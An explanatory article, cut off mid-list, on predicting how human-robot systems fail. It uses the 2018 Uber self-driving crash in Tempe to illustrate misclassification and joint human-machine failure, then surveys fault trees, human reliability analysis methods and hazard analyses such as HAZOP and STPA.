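# Predicting how human-robot systems behave when situations are misread or parts fail

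## What a human-robot system is and what makes it hard to predict

A human-robot system is a robot, or another machine that acts without step-by-step commands, together with the people who use it, supervise it or work beside it. Examples include an assembly arm and the worker who hands it parts, a delivery robot and the hospital staff in its corridors, and a self-driving test car and the employee in its driving seat. Engineers analyse the machine and people as one system because the result depends on how each interprets the situation, what each does, and whether either notices when the other has gone wrong. Methods for predicting this behaviour come from reliability engineering, human-factors psychology, robotics and computer science.

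One well-documented accident illustrates most of the concepts. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car belonged to the self-driving division of Uber, the ride-hailing company. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents.

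### The Tempe crash

Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo, with cameras, radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and its own driving software. One employee, the operator, sat at the wheel. Her job was to watch the road and the software, and to take over in an emergency. The software had been driving for about 19 minutes, on a route that she had completed 73 times in automated mode and that Uber's fleet had covered about 50,000 times.

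The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash, when the car was about 350 feet away. It tracked her until impact but never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Software's classification | Predicted path | What the car or operator did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Nothing detected yet | None | Operator looks down toward her phone |
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None | Car travels at 44 mph |
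| 5.2 | Other (from lidar) | Standing still | No response |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still | No response |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | No response |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and the left lane | Car plans to slow for a right turn ahead |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still | No response |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left | No response |
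| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane | Software plans to steer around the object |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Software registers an emergency and suppresses braking |
| About 1 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Operator looks up |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Alert sounds; software starts a plan to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Operator turns the wheel, at 39 mph |

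The label changes mattered because the software used an object's class to predict its motion. It assigned each object a typical goal based on its class (a vehicle in a lane will follow the lane) and combined that goal with the object's earlier positions. Whenever the class changed, the software stopped using the earlier positions. An object labelled "other" had no goal either, so the software predicted that it would stay where it was. Pedestrians away from a crosswalk had no explicit goal, but the software could still predict a crossing from their observed speed if it kept classifying them as pedestrians, which it never did with Herzberg because it never classified her as a pedestrian at all.

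In an emergency, the software withheld braking for one second while it checked the hazard and computed another path, or while the operator took over. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that called for braking harder than 7 m/s² (about 0.7 g) or for a very abrupt change in braking. The software did not alert the operator when the second began. Uber told the NTSB that it had added the pause because false alarms would have caused violent, needless manoeuvres. After the pause, the software would brake to its permitted maximum only if that would prevent the collision. At 43 mph, a car braking at 7 m/s² needs about 27 metres to stop, and about 22 remained when the emergency began, so the software sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. Volvo's own emergency brake might have acted, but Uber had it switched off during automated driving, partly because the two sets of radar could interfere.

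The operator had spent 34 percent of the moving time looking down toward the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. She looked there 23 times in the last three minutes. She told investigators that she had been attending to the tablet operators use to interact with the software, but the tablet recorded no interaction at that time, and her phone account was streaming a television show throughout the trip.

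### Misreading, action selection and joint failure

Three things made those six seconds hard to predict, and for each there is some evidence of what would have happened without it.

Interpretive uncertainty is uncertainty about how a person or robot will read a situation, including what is there, what state it is in, and what others intend. After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's history when its classification changes and to allow for people who cross outside crosswalks. In Uber's simulation of the same evening, the new version classified the pedestrian correctly 4.5 seconds before the actual time of impact and braked in time. This is good evidence that the misreading contributed to the crash, but weaker evidence that the new software would prevent other misreadings, because Uber's engineers already knew which case it had to handle.

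Action selection is the choice of what to do, given a reading of the situation. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software still misclassified Herzberg, but it had detected an object on a collision course, and it withheld braking. Volvo simulated what its factory-fitted emergency brake would have done. The brake would have come on 1.4 seconds before impact, only slightly earlier, and it avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of Herzberg's walk. In the other three, it cut the impact speed to below 10 mph. Volvo assumed perfect sensors and was testing its own product, so 17 in 20 is probably too high. It is still plausible that braking could have prevented the collision without stopping the car, by delaying it long enough for Herzberg to get clear. *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (Macrae, 2022), a reanalysis of the crash, cites a police calculation that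 she needed to walk only another 2.1 feet to be clear, which takes about half a second at an ordinary walking pace.

The remaining source is joint failure, in which the robot and the person fail in the same episode and neither corrects the other. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start a response that prevented the crash. Uber's design relied on such a driver, and the one-second pause was partly meant to give the driver time to act.

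Sources disagree about how much the operator was to blame for her lapse. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors. Green, in *Death By Uber 4*, a page on his own website, finds this inexplicable, because he thinks so many routine circuits made a loss of vigilance inevitable. The board's own analysis largely supports him, citing research showing that people get worse at catching an automated system's failures as those failures become rarer. But streaming a television show, unlike a wandering mind, is a choice. Blame matters less for forecasting, because there was already evidence that operators might not watch the road. By February 2018 Uber had caught 18 of them breaking its rule against using phones, so anyone listing what could go wrong had good reason to put an inattentive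 operator near the top.

### Who predicts, what, and how far ahead

Calling a system "predictable" means little without saying who is predicting, what they are predicting and how far ahead. From here on, predictability means how well a stated observer (an analyst, an operator or the robot itself) can say in advance what the system will do over a stated period and under stated conditions. Roboticists have formal measures for some kinds of predictability.

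How predictable the Tempe crash was depends on what is being predicted, from what information, and how far ahead. Between September 2016 and the crash, Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves. In 33 of them another vehicle hit the Uber car, and 25 of those were rear-end collisions. An analyst therefore had decent data for predicting the number of rear-end collisions in the next year, but almost no data for predicting the fatal crash, because the Uber car had struck something in only two cases, neither involving a pedestrian. A programmer with the source code could have predicted how the software would treat an object whose label kept changing, but not on which night the car would meet one. One second before impact, almost any onlooker could have predicted the collision, but too late for the prediction to be useful.

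A deterministic system can still surprise its user. The rule that discarded an object's history worked the same way every time, yet an operator who had never heard of the rule could not have foreseen its effect on a woman with a bicycle. Random failures can also happen at a known rate. If a gripper drops one part in 500 purely by chance, nobody can say which part will fall, but the factory manager can plan for two drops in every thousand.

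In *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties*, Gansch and Adee imagine a universe of two planets. Newton's laws give the position of both planets at any future time. An observer who knows no mechanics can instead record the planets' positions repeatedly and estimate the probability of finding a planet in each region of the sky. Both models are correct and useful, so whether the system counts as deterministic or random depends partly on the model the analyst chose.

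Predictability is also different from safety. Anyone who knew Uber's design could have predicted, with near certainty, that the software would not brake hard just to soften an unavoidable crash. This behavior was dangerous, and Uber later removed it. A toy robot that wanders at random around a padded room, by contrast, is unpredictable but safe. The two properties sometimes conflict. Uber suppressed sudden braking so that the car would not brake hard for false alarms, which presumably made its motion easier for its occupant and drivers behind to anticipate. It also increased the risk to anyone in front of the car.

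### Faults, failures, hazards and risk

A failure occurs when a person or machine stops doing what its task requires. A fault is a possible cause of a failure, such as a cracked sensor, a missing line of code, or a gap in training. A hazard is a system state that can lead to harm in some conditions, and risk combines the probability of that harm with its severity.

The first two terms are hard to apply to the Tempe crash. Connecticut Public (2018) quoted the preliminary investigation's finding that there were "no faults or diagnostic messages" and that the self-driving system was operating normally. The final report also records no sensor or system failure. If a fault is a departure from the specification, no one found one in the car, which did what Uber had built it to do.

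Gansch and Adee, of the engineering company Bosch, treat this as a separate kind of threat called a performance limitation. The classical account, in which a fault causes an error and the error causes a failure, assumes a complete description of correct behaviour, which nobody can write for a machine that has to interpret an open street. The wider definitions avoid this problem but are less precise. Under them, the software failed because avoiding people in the road was part of its task, and the omission of pedestrians who cross between junctions was a design fault. The rest of the analysis uses these wider definitions.

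The hazard was a car at 44 mph closing on a person whom neither the software nor the operator had recognised. Whether it led to harm depended on differences as small as half a second of walking. This is one reason safety engineers try to forecast hazards as well as accidents. The same hazard may have occurred on earlier circuits without causing a crash, and so would not appear in the crash record.

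### Chance variation and lack of knowledge

A forecast can be uncertain because the outcome varies by chance (aleatory uncertainty) or because the forecaster lacks information (epistemic uncertainty). Only epistemic uncertainty shrinks as information comes in. This distinction is separate from the one between random and deterministic systems, though the two are easy to confuse. Simula's *UncerTax*, a classification of uncertainty in robots that adapt their own behaviour, lists inaccurate model parameters as deterministic and network trouble as stochastic (random), but counts both as lack of knowledge.

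Gansch and Adee show how to combine the kinds of uncertainty in one calculation. They imagine a camera whose software can recognize only cars and pedestrians. Of the objects it encounters, 60 percent are cars, 30 percent are pedestrians and 10 percent are something else. A perception error table gives the probability of each possible reading for each true situation. When the object is a pedestrian, the camera reports a pedestrian with probability 0.9, a car with probability 0.005 and nothing with probability 0.045. The remaining 0.05 goes to an entry marked "car/pedestrian", which is not a camera output but represents the analysts' doubt about how well the classifier performs.

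The 60-30-10 split is chance variation in what turns up. The 0.05 is lack of knowledge, and more testing would reduce it. The last 10 percent of objects represent what the two authors call ontological uncertainty, meaning things absent from the model altogether. It is still a lack of knowledge, but of a stubborn sort, since no amount of testing on cars and pedestrians will cure it. It also has an outsized effect. With the invented figures of the example, unknown objects account for nearly two thirds of the occasions on which the camera reports nothing. (The share is approximate, because the published row for unknown objects adds up to 0.9 instead of 1.)

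Whether a situation counts as unknown depends on whose knowledge is meant. Before the Tempe crash, Uber's software had no goal for a pedestrian crossing between junctions, but the company's trainers knew about such pedestrians and used motorised dummies on a closed course to teach operators to expect them.

The misreading was also systematic. The software assigned Herzberg at least seven successive classifications, and all were wrong. If it had been right nine times in ten, as in the camera example, and its errors had been independent, seven errors in a row would occur about once in ten million tries. The better explanation is that something about the case (a person on foot, a bicycle beside her, no crosswalk) made the classifier fail each time. Hunter, McDermid and Burton (2024), in *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems*, warn that in driverless trains, too, a good average can conceal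 a rare class of situations that the machine consistently handles badly. Fifty thousand circuits of a road provide little evidence about such situations if they hardly ever occurred on those circuits.

The same difficulty arises with people. Simula classes human interaction errors and unexpected human behaviour as chance variation, which may be the best an analyst can do without knowing anything about the people involved. But what counts as chance depends on how far the analyst investigates. In Tempe, an inward-facing camera was recording the operator's gaze, and a supervisor who had watched the recordings could have forecast the operator's distraction much better than an average rate would.

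### Two loops that feed each other

The robot and the person each go through a cycle of sensing, interpreting, deciding and acting, and each senses what the other does. Earlier in the same trip, the two cycles had worked together as Uber intended. A little over 19 minutes before the crash, the software sounded an alert because it was about to hand back control. The operator heard it, understood that she had to drive, and took control three seconds later. The software registered her input and gave up control. She noted the event on the tablet and switched the automation back on ten seconds later.

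In the final six seconds, the car and its operator exchanged almost no information. The car's radar and lidar sensed an object, which the software repeatedly interpreted. For the first four seconds, each interpretation placed the object outside the car's path, and the car drove on. At 1.5 seconds before impact the software planned to steer around the object, at 1.2 seconds it registered an emergency and withheld braking, and it did not sound an alert or start a plan to slow down until 0.2 seconds. The operator was looking at the console, so she had no new information about the road and went on as before. *Understanding the Uncertainty Loop of Human-Robot Interaction* (Leusmann, Wang and colleagues, 2023) offers a way to locate where communication failed. It divides the exchange into six points, three for each party: taking in the other's signs of doubt, being in doubt oneself, and expressing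 that doubt. The paper is about robots that hold conversations, but the scheme also applies here. The car's classification of the object kept changing for more than a second, which is a kind of doubt, but the tablet went on displaying the route and the car's movement, and nothing communicated the doubt to the operator, whose job was to resolve it.

An alert at the start of the one-second pause might not have saved Herzberg. It would have left the operator 1.2 seconds to react, and she had taken three seconds to respond to the earlier alert, although that was not an emergency. An alert at the first change of label would have left enough time for an ordinary reaction. No one knows how many false alarms this approach would also have produced on a system that changed labels so readily.

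The software also had no information about whether the driver was looking at the road, even though it paused so that the driver could intervene. The inward-facing camera stored video for supervisors, who rarely reviewed it. Uber later fitted a system that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds.

Herzberg also had to interpret the situation. She turned her head toward the car about a second before it hit her. The NTSB could not determine whether she had missed the car, misjudged its speed or assumed it would brake for her, and thought it possible that drugs had impaired her judgement. The car was slowing at that moment for its planned right turn, and an onlooker could easily have mistaken this for giving way.

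Mistakes that pass along these links can also combine. Cámara, Mirandola and Tei (2026), in *Uncertainty Interaction in Software-intensive Systems (UNISON)*, the report of a research workshop, describe a hospital robot with an unreliable estimate of its battery charge and an overly simple map of obstacles. With a good battery estimate, the robot can replan after a collision and still arrive, but with both defects it may plan a route that it lacks the energy to finish. They call an interaction relevant when several uncertainties together push a system across a decision boundary that no smaller set of them would cross, or make crossing it much more likely. The report gives no count of how often this happens, but the Tempe crash closely fits the definition. The crash probably would not have happened if the software had read Herzberg correctly, or if the operator had been watching, in which case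 the operator would probably have just noted the misreading on the tablet.

Researchers try to predict how these systems behave in five ways. The first is to assign probabilities to robot faults and human errors and combine them, often in fault trees, which trace an accident back to its possible causes. The second, hazard analysis, looks for unsafe interactions between parts that each work as designed. The third is to observe how people and robots adjust to each other in practice. The fourth, formal modelling, represents the person and the robot mathematically and computes what can happen. The fifth is to try to make the two predictable to each other while they operate. Researchers who use these approaches disagree about whether the numbers for human error and machine perception are good enough to calculate with, whether the person and the robot fail independently, and whether any analysis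 can identify in advance the situations that one of them will misread.

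## Assigning probabilities to robot faults and human errors

Reliability engineers have to advise on designs before any accident has happened. A factory may have to choose between a second laser scanner and a warning horn, or a regulator may limit the expected number of deaths per year. Both require an estimate of how often things will go wrong, and an engineer who leaves people out of that estimate in effect assumes that they never make errors. In *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, a training course for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), Kelly and Boring (2009) list comparing designs and deciding what to fix first among the main reasons for calculating probabilities. They also cite a 1985 NRC study that put the human contribution to risk at nuclear power plants at 50 to 70 percent.

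Rough probabilities can be useful. Estimates that may be wrong by a factor of three can still distinguish two designs whose accident rates differ by a factor of 50.

### From single parts to whole accidents

In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst lists every way each part of a system can fail, what would cause the failure, and how it would affect the rest of the system. For a laser scanner that watches the entrance to a robot's enclosure, or cell, the list might include a dead scanner, a dirty window that shortens its range, and a loose mounting that points the beam over people's heads.

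In a version called FMECA, the analyst also scores each failure's severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, and multiplies the scores into a risk priority number. On the usual scales of 1 to 10, a dirty window with scores of 9, 4 and 6 gets 216. These numbers are useful only for ranking, because a failure with 216 does not necessarily carry twice the risk of one with 108. Kaber and Zahabi (2016), in *An Enhanced Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment Method*, add that the risk priority number ignores ageing. The analyst also considers failures one at a time, so dangerous combinations are easy to miss.

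A fault tree shows how events can combine to cause an accident. The analyst starts from the accident, called the top event, and works back through its possible causes until each branch ends in a basic event, one simple enough to have its own probability. Logic gates join the events. The event above an OR gate occurs if any of the inputs occurs, while the event above an AND gate requires all of them. If the inputs to an AND gate are independent, the analyst multiplies their probabilities. At an OR gate, the analyst usually adds the probabilities, which slightly overstates the result but is a close approximation when they are small.

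Kelly and Boring work through a case in which operators fail to isolate part of a reactor's cooling system. The operators fail if they do not restore signal power (probability 0.01), if they do not restore control power (0.01), or if they leave two valves open (0.01 for the first and 0.5 for the second). An AND gate combines the two valve errors, so together they contribute 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. The OR gate at the top gives approximately 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.005 = 0.025; the exact figure is 0.0248. The 0.5 is presumably so high because an operator who has forgotten one valve will often forget the other. If the probability were 0.01 for each valve, the pair would contribute only 0.0001.

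A minimal cut set is a combination of basic events that is just enough to cause the top event; if any one is removed, the rest are not enough. The three in this tree are losing signal power, losing control power, and leaving both valves open. Engineers often look at the cut sets before the probabilities, because any event that forms a set by itself can cause the top event alone. Here the two single-member sets account for 80 percent of the total probability.

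An event tree runs forward in time from an initiating event and branches wherever something can succeed or fail. Kelly and Boring draw the same task as an event tree and add a pump, which the supervisor can switch on if the operators forget. On one path to failure, the operators restore both power supplies, miss the first valve, close the second and forget the pump, and the supervisor doesn't switch it on either. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of that path. Event trees show the order of events and the chances of recovery better than fault trees do, so engineers often use both, with a fault tree to calculate the probability of each branch.

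### Estimating a human error probability

Engineers estimate the probability of hardware faults from tests and maintenance records. For human errors, they use human reliability analysis to estimate a human error probability, the expected share of opportunities at which a person does a given step wrongly or skips it. Most methods follow much the same procedure, which can be applied to a task such as entering a robot cell to clear a jammed part.

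The analyst begins by breaking the task down. The technician stops the robot, switches off its power, padlocks the switch (a procedure called lockout/tagout), checks that the arm cannot move, clears the jam, leaves, removes the padlock and restarts the line. The analyst then asks what could go wrong at each step. Kelly and Boring use categories from the psychologist James Reason:

- A slip is a wrong action by someone who understands the situation, such as switching off the neighbouring robot.
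- A lapse is an omission by someone who understands the situation, such as forgetting the padlock.
- A mistake follows from a wrong picture of the situation, such as believing that a robot waiting for its next part has no power.
- A violation is deliberate, such as leaving off the padlock to save time.

To save work, the analyst can first give every error a high probability, such as 0.5, and set aside those that still barely affect the top event's probability. Each remaining error gets a base rate, which the analyst adjusts for the conditions. In SPAR-H, an NRC method, the base rate for errors in carrying out an action is 0.001. The analyst multiplies this by 10 if the technician has only just enough time and by 3 if the training is poor. If both apply, the probability of forgetting the padlock rises to 0.03. The analyst then allows for anyone who might catch the error, and for dependence,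 the degree to which one error makes the next more likely.

The result is the middle of a range. In Kelly and Boring's example, a median of 0.001 with an error factor of 5 gives a range from 0.0002 to 0.005, which should contain the true value nine times in ten. They put the error probability for ordinary human performance between 0.001 and 0.01, far worse than typical hardware. They consider lower figures unrealistic, though regulation makes it tempting to use them.

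### Where four methods get their numbers

In *Fifty Years of THERP and Human Reliability Analysis*, Boring (2012) cites a review that found 39 methods of human reliability analysis. Boring traces much of their common procedure to THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction. Alan Swain presented an early version in 1962. During the 1960s, he and his colleagues at Sandia, a US weapons laboratory, collected error rates mainly to support the reliability of nuclear weapons assembly. They later applied the method to power plants, where serious events were too rare to supply much data, so analysts often had to rely on expert judgement.

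| Method | Main source of its numbers | Slips and lapses | Misdiagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| THERP (final handbook 1983) | Weapons work, nuclear plant experience, expert judgement | Tables of probabilities for small steps, such as reading a gauge | Falls with time: 0.1 after 10 minutes, 0.01 after 20, 0.001 after 30 |
| HEART (1986) | Its developer's reading of human-factors research | Base rate for the type of task, multiplied for conditions | No separate calculation; the analyst picks a harder or less familiar type of task |
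| CREAM (1998) | Values compiled from earlier handbooks and studies | 0.003 for an action of the wrong type | 0.2 for a faulty diagnosis |
| SPAR-H (2005) | Largely THERP, compared with other methods | 0.001 for an action | 0.01 for a diagnosis |

HEART relies more on the analyst's judgment than SPAR-H does. A shortage of time can multiply the base rate by up to 11 and inexperience by up to 3, but the analyst decides how much of each effect applies. For the padlock, a reasonable base rate is 0.003. With half of each effect, the multipliers are 6 and 2 and the error probability is 0.036, close to SPAR-H's 0.03. With the full effects, it is 0.099.

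The base rates for misdiagnosis differ much more than those for slips. CREAM's 0.2 is 20 times SPAR-H's 0.01, although the two categories do not match exactly. SPAR-H can also produce odd results. Suppose the technician has to judge whether the robot has power, again with little time and poor training. For a diagnosis, each condition multiplies the base rate by 10, so the probability of error is 0.01 × 10 × 10 = 1, which means the technician would always be wrong. SPAR-H has a correction that would lower this to about 0.5, but the rules require it only when at least three conditions are bad.

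THERP's curve has a different problem for robots, because it applies to a control-room crew with minutes to think. It gives a failure probability of 1 at one minute, and the Tempe operator had only a few seconds. The curve gives the same probability for every design with less than a minute's warning, so it can't help in choosing between them.

Gertman, Blackman and colleagues (1992), in *INTENT*, give two reasons why risk assessments usually left out decision errors: analysts found them hard to imagine in advance, and had no method for estimating their probabilities from existing data, which INTENT was an attempt to supply. The NRC's newer IDHEAS-ECA method divides a human action into detection, understanding, decision-making, execution and coordination between teams, and lists ways each can fail. This suits robots better, because a worker who never saw the arm move needs a different remedy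 from one who saw it but thought it was parking. The NRC's data for this family of methods still come largely from nuclear operations and simulators, along with experiments, records from other industries and expert judgement.

Boring defends the older approach, pointing out that the THERP handbook does discuss cognition and context, and that analysts still use it widely and successfully while some of its successors have few users. The procedure can also be worth following when its probability estimates are poor. The second purpose of Sandia National Laboratories' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*, the final version of THERP, is to help users recognise equipment and written procedures that make errors more likely. An analyst who has listed the steps for clearing a jam may notice that the robots' power switches are identical and unlabelled,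 and can recommend labels without calculating anything.

### A robot cell with independent failures

Engineers have applied these tools to robots with fairly few changes. In *Errors in Human-Robot Interaction Accidents*, Guo, Zuo and colleagues (2024) report that most safety-engineering studies of human-robot collaboration use FMEA, fault trees or hazard and operability studies, which check a process for deviations from its design. They warn that these methods all came from industries where conditions are static or predictable. Kaber and Zahabi combine the reliability of the person and the automation into one figure and use it to adjust a standard risk index. Engineers can rank hazards by the resulting score, but they cannot check it against a yearly limit because it is not a frequency. Kaber and Zahabi say the method still needs testing on real cases.

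A small fault tree can give the frequency of a joint failure, in which a robot starts with someone inside its cell and neither reacts. Suppose the robot misses a person entering once in 1,000 entries, and the person misses the robot's start once in 100. An AND gate combines these two inputs, so the probability of the top event, the joint failure, is 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000 entries. With 10,000 entries a year, about 40 each working day, the expected number of joint failures is 0.1 a year, and the chance of at least one in a given year is about 9.5 percent.

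The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The robot is due to start during every entry. If it starts during only one entry in five, the rate falls to 0.02 a year.
- A robot that detects the person always stays still, and a person who notices the start always gets clear in time.
- The person misses 1 start in 100 whether or not the robot has missed the person. This is the independence assumption, and it may well be false.
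- Both rates come from entries like the ones in this factory, and neither changes during the year.
- Nothing else intervenes, such as a gate that cuts the power or a colleague with an emergency stop.
- A joint failure counts even if nobody gets hurt. If the arm would hit the person in one case out of four, the expected number of injuries is 0.025 a year.

With these assumptions, the engineer can compare designs. If the limit is 0.01 joint failures a year, the cell's joint failure rate must fall by a factor of ten. Either a second scanner that catches nine out of ten of the people the first one misses or a horn that cuts missed starts to 1 in 1,000 would be enough, and the horn may be cheaper. The engineer can also check how much the less certain number, the person's error rate, affects the result. If it could be five times higher or lower, the estimate ranges from 0.02 to 0.5 joint failures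 a year, and even the lower end exceeds the limit.

Accident reports support the general structure of this tree but not its numbers. Guo and colleagues coded 262 reports of accidents with robots, 54 of them from the US workplace safety regulator. The most common pairing of human and robot error was inadequate lockout/tagout with a robot that could not detect people and stop for them. Such a robot detects no one, so its input to the AND gate is 1 instead of 0.001. If the person still misses one start in 100, the expected number of joint failures rises from 0.1 to 100 a year. An analyst therefore has to check that a cell has a working detector before looking up how often detectors fail. The missing probabilities can't be calculated from the reports, because they leave out the entries that ended safely.

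### Misreadings, timing and feedback

A fault tree that covers only component failures would have missed the software's misreading in the Tempe crash. An FMEA of that car would presumably have listed radar failure and brakes failing to engage, neither of which happened.

Reliability engineers can reply that a misreading may be a basic event like any other. Suppose the robot's miss rate of 0.001 has two sources. Hardware faults account for 0.0002. In 1 entry in 100 the person is carrying a large panel, and in 8 percent of those cases the software mistakes the person and panel together for a piece of equipment, which adds 0.01 × 0.08 = 0.0008. Perfect hardware would therefore remove only a fifth of the risk. A perception error table, like the one for Gansch and Adee's camera, could supply the 8 percent. The split also casts doubt on the independence assumption, because a panel that hides the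 person from the robot may also block the person's view of it. This approach works for misreadings that somebody has thought of, but the tree omits any others and so in effect gives them a probability of zero.

Another difficulty is that an ordinary AND gate ignores the order in which its inputs occur. A cell might have a main scanner, a backup, and a switch that turns on the backup when the main scanner fails. If the switch fails first, the cell is left blind when the main scanner fails, but if the main scanner fails first, the backup is already running and the switch no longer matters. Dynamic fault trees handle such cases with a priority AND gate, which gives the top event only if the inputs fail in a stated order. Other gates represent spare parts or a single event that disables several parts at once. If the switch and main scanner each have a 1 percent chance of failing during the year,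 with constant failure rates and no repairs, an ordinary AND gate puts the chance of a blind cell at 1 in 10,000, and a priority AND gate puts it at 1 in 20,000.

Solving a dynamic tree takes a much larger calculation. Analysts usually list the states the system can be in and the rates at which it moves between them. Twenty parts that can each be working or broken give about a million states.

Time also matters within a single episode. Kelly and Boring compare the time a response needs with the time available. In one reactor sequence, the necessary steps take 197.5 minutes and core damage follows after six hours, which leaves a comfortable margin. An analyst can make the same comparison for a robot, with both times measured in seconds. The braking pause in Tempe left the operator far less time than she had needed to answer an earlier alert, so an event tree with a branch for "operator takes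 over during the pause" should have given that branch a probability close to zero. An analyst can see this from estimates of the two times, without a dynamic tree.

Feedback between person and robot is harder to include in a fault tree, because causes in the tree run in one direction, from the basic events up to the accident. The tree cannot represent how a person changes in response to the robot. For example, a worker may gradually give up looking because the robot has always stopped. If the worker's chance of missing the robot's start rises from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10, the expected number of times a year that the robot and the worker both fail rises from 0.1 to 1, although every part of the robot is as reliable as before. An engineer can measure again after six months and recalculate, but workers will have been exposed to any added risk in the meantime.

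Simulation is the most promising response. Boring calls these methods a third generation. A virtual person works through a scenario with virtual equipment, and the computer generates the person's decisions as events unfold instead of reading them from a table. Repeating the run many times gives the frequency of each outcome. Kelly and Boring caution that many such programs estimate task times rather than error rates, and that developers first have to calibrate the virtual person extensively against human performance in known situations. There may be few such situations for a new kind of robot.

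## Looking for unsafe interactions between parts that work

Many accidents happen even though every part works as designed. A person or machine misreads the situation and gives a command that would be right in a different one. Safety engineers who start from such cases look for these commands early in the design and write rules that block them, often before anyone has estimated how frequently they would occur.

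Leveson and Thomas (2018) give the loss of the Mars Polar Lander as an example in the *STPA Handbook*. The spacecraft slowed its descent with engines, and its software had to shut them off at touchdown, which it detected through sensors on the legs. The same sensors gave false signals when the legs unfolded in flight. Engineers knew this would happen, but the software's requirements did not include it. The software was not supposed to be running yet, but its developers had it start early to spread the load on the processor. It registered the false signals as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

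In a second case, in Moscow in 2012, a Tupolev aircraft and its pilots both misread the situation during landing. The aircraft touched down so softly, in a crosswind, that the switches sensing weight on its wheels did not activate. Without that signal, the thrust reversers, which slow an aircraft after landing, would not deploy. The pilots expected them to deploy as usual and applied high engine power to stop sooner. The aircraft sped up and hit a highway embankment.

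The lander's software did fail under the wide definition of failure used here, so the claim that nothing failed depends partly on the definition. Testing each part on its own would probably have missed the problem, because parts can behave differently together. Leveson and Thomas describe a flight simulator whose rudder pedals kept breaking, although the same pedals lasted in real aircraft. Pilots braked longer and harder than they needed to because the simulator did not show the small dip of the nose as an aircraft stops, so the best repair was to the software.

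Leveson and Thomas say there are hundreds of such cases. Their examples show that this type of accident happens, but not what share of all accidents it makes up.

### Guide words

One way to search for unsafe interactions is to go through a description of how the system should work and ask how the real system could depart from each item. In hazard and operability analysis (HAZOP), a method from the process industries, a team combines each quantity in a process with a short list of guide words such as "more", "less" and "reverse". For "flow" and "reverse", the team considers what would happen if the product ran backwards through a pipe, what could cause it, and what would prevent harm.

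A robot that helps someone out of a chair has no obvious equivalent of flow. *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML* (Guiochet, 2016) instead applies the guide words to three types of diagram from UML, a notation software engineers already use to describe systems. A use case describes a task and the conditions that must hold before, during and after it. A sequence diagram shows the messages between person and robot in order, including physical ones such as a push on a handle. A state machine shows the robot's operating modes and what makes it switch between them.

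His main example is MIRAS, a robotic walking frame that helps patients in elderly care stand up, walk and sit down. The standing-up task has nine conditions, including that the robot is in front of the patient and that the battery has enough charge to lift the patient and later help them sit down. Applying six guide words to each condition gives 54 possible deviations. "No" means that the robot never checks the condition, and "early" and "late" mean that it checks at the wrong moment. "Other than" means that it misreads the condition as true when it is false, or as false when it is true.

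The analyst considered a robot that starts to lift a patient with too little battery charge. It would stop partway and the patient could fall, so the analyst recommended using the lower bound of the charge estimate. A robot that refuses to start although it has enough charge would only confuse the patient.

One analyst did most of the work in each of three projects, and no study took more than half a month. For PHRIENDS, a mobile factory robot with an arm, the analyst considered 297 deviations from the use-case conditions and found 179 meaningful. The guide word "other than" produced 95 of these. It has an advantage in the count because a condition can be misjudged in two directions, but the analyst also found every "other than" deviation meaningful, compared with only three of the 39 produced by "late". Possible misreadings seem easy to identify systematically once someone has written down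 the conditions.

However, analysts apply guide words only to conditions that someone has written down. Guiochet points out that the diagrams do not record the surroundings, such as lighting, which could change both the deviations and their consequences. This is a serious gap for a robot that relies on cameras.

SHARD (Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design) adapts HAZOP to computer-based systems. The analyst follows information from part to part and uses only five guide words. For a robot that fetches a drink, they might prompt the following deviations:

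- **Omission:** the robot does not respond to the request.
- **Commission:** it brings a drink that nobody asked for.
- **Early:** it lets go of the cup before the person has gripped it.
- **Late:** it arrives after the person has given up and tried to stand.
- **Value:** it misjudges the cup's weight and grips too hard.

For each deviation, the analyst records possible causes, effects, existing protection and any change the design needs.

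### From losses to unsafe commands

In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Leveson developed, the analyst starts with the outcomes to avoid and works back to the commands that could cause them. *An STPA Safety Analysis Case Study of a Collaborative Robot Application* (Adriaensen, Pintelon and colleagues, 2021) applies STPA to a robot with a heavy arm on a wheeled base. In mode 1, the robot drives itself between jobs. In mode 2, the base stays still while an operator guides the arm by two handles to pick up a tool. In mode 3, the operator stands between the robot and a concrete structure and drills into the concrete, while the base follows the operator sideways.

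The analyst first lists the losses, which here are injury, damage to the robot, damage to its surroundings and an unfinished job. The analyst then lists the hazards, which are system states that would lead to a loss in the worst conditions. One hazard is that the base moves while the operator is picking up a tool. Each hazard leads to a constraint, in this case that the base must stay motionless in mode 2.

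The analyst then draws the control structure, a diagram showing who or what commands each part and what feedback it returns. The operator selects the mode and guides the arm. A control module uses the mode, the distance to nearby people and a position signal to generate steering and driving commands, and feedback from the wheels shows how they have moved.

For each command in the diagram, the analyst looks for unsafe control actions, meaning commands, or missing commands, that lead to a hazard in a particular context. There are four kinds, which for this robot could include these:

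- A necessary command is missing: the operator is too close and the base receives no stop command.
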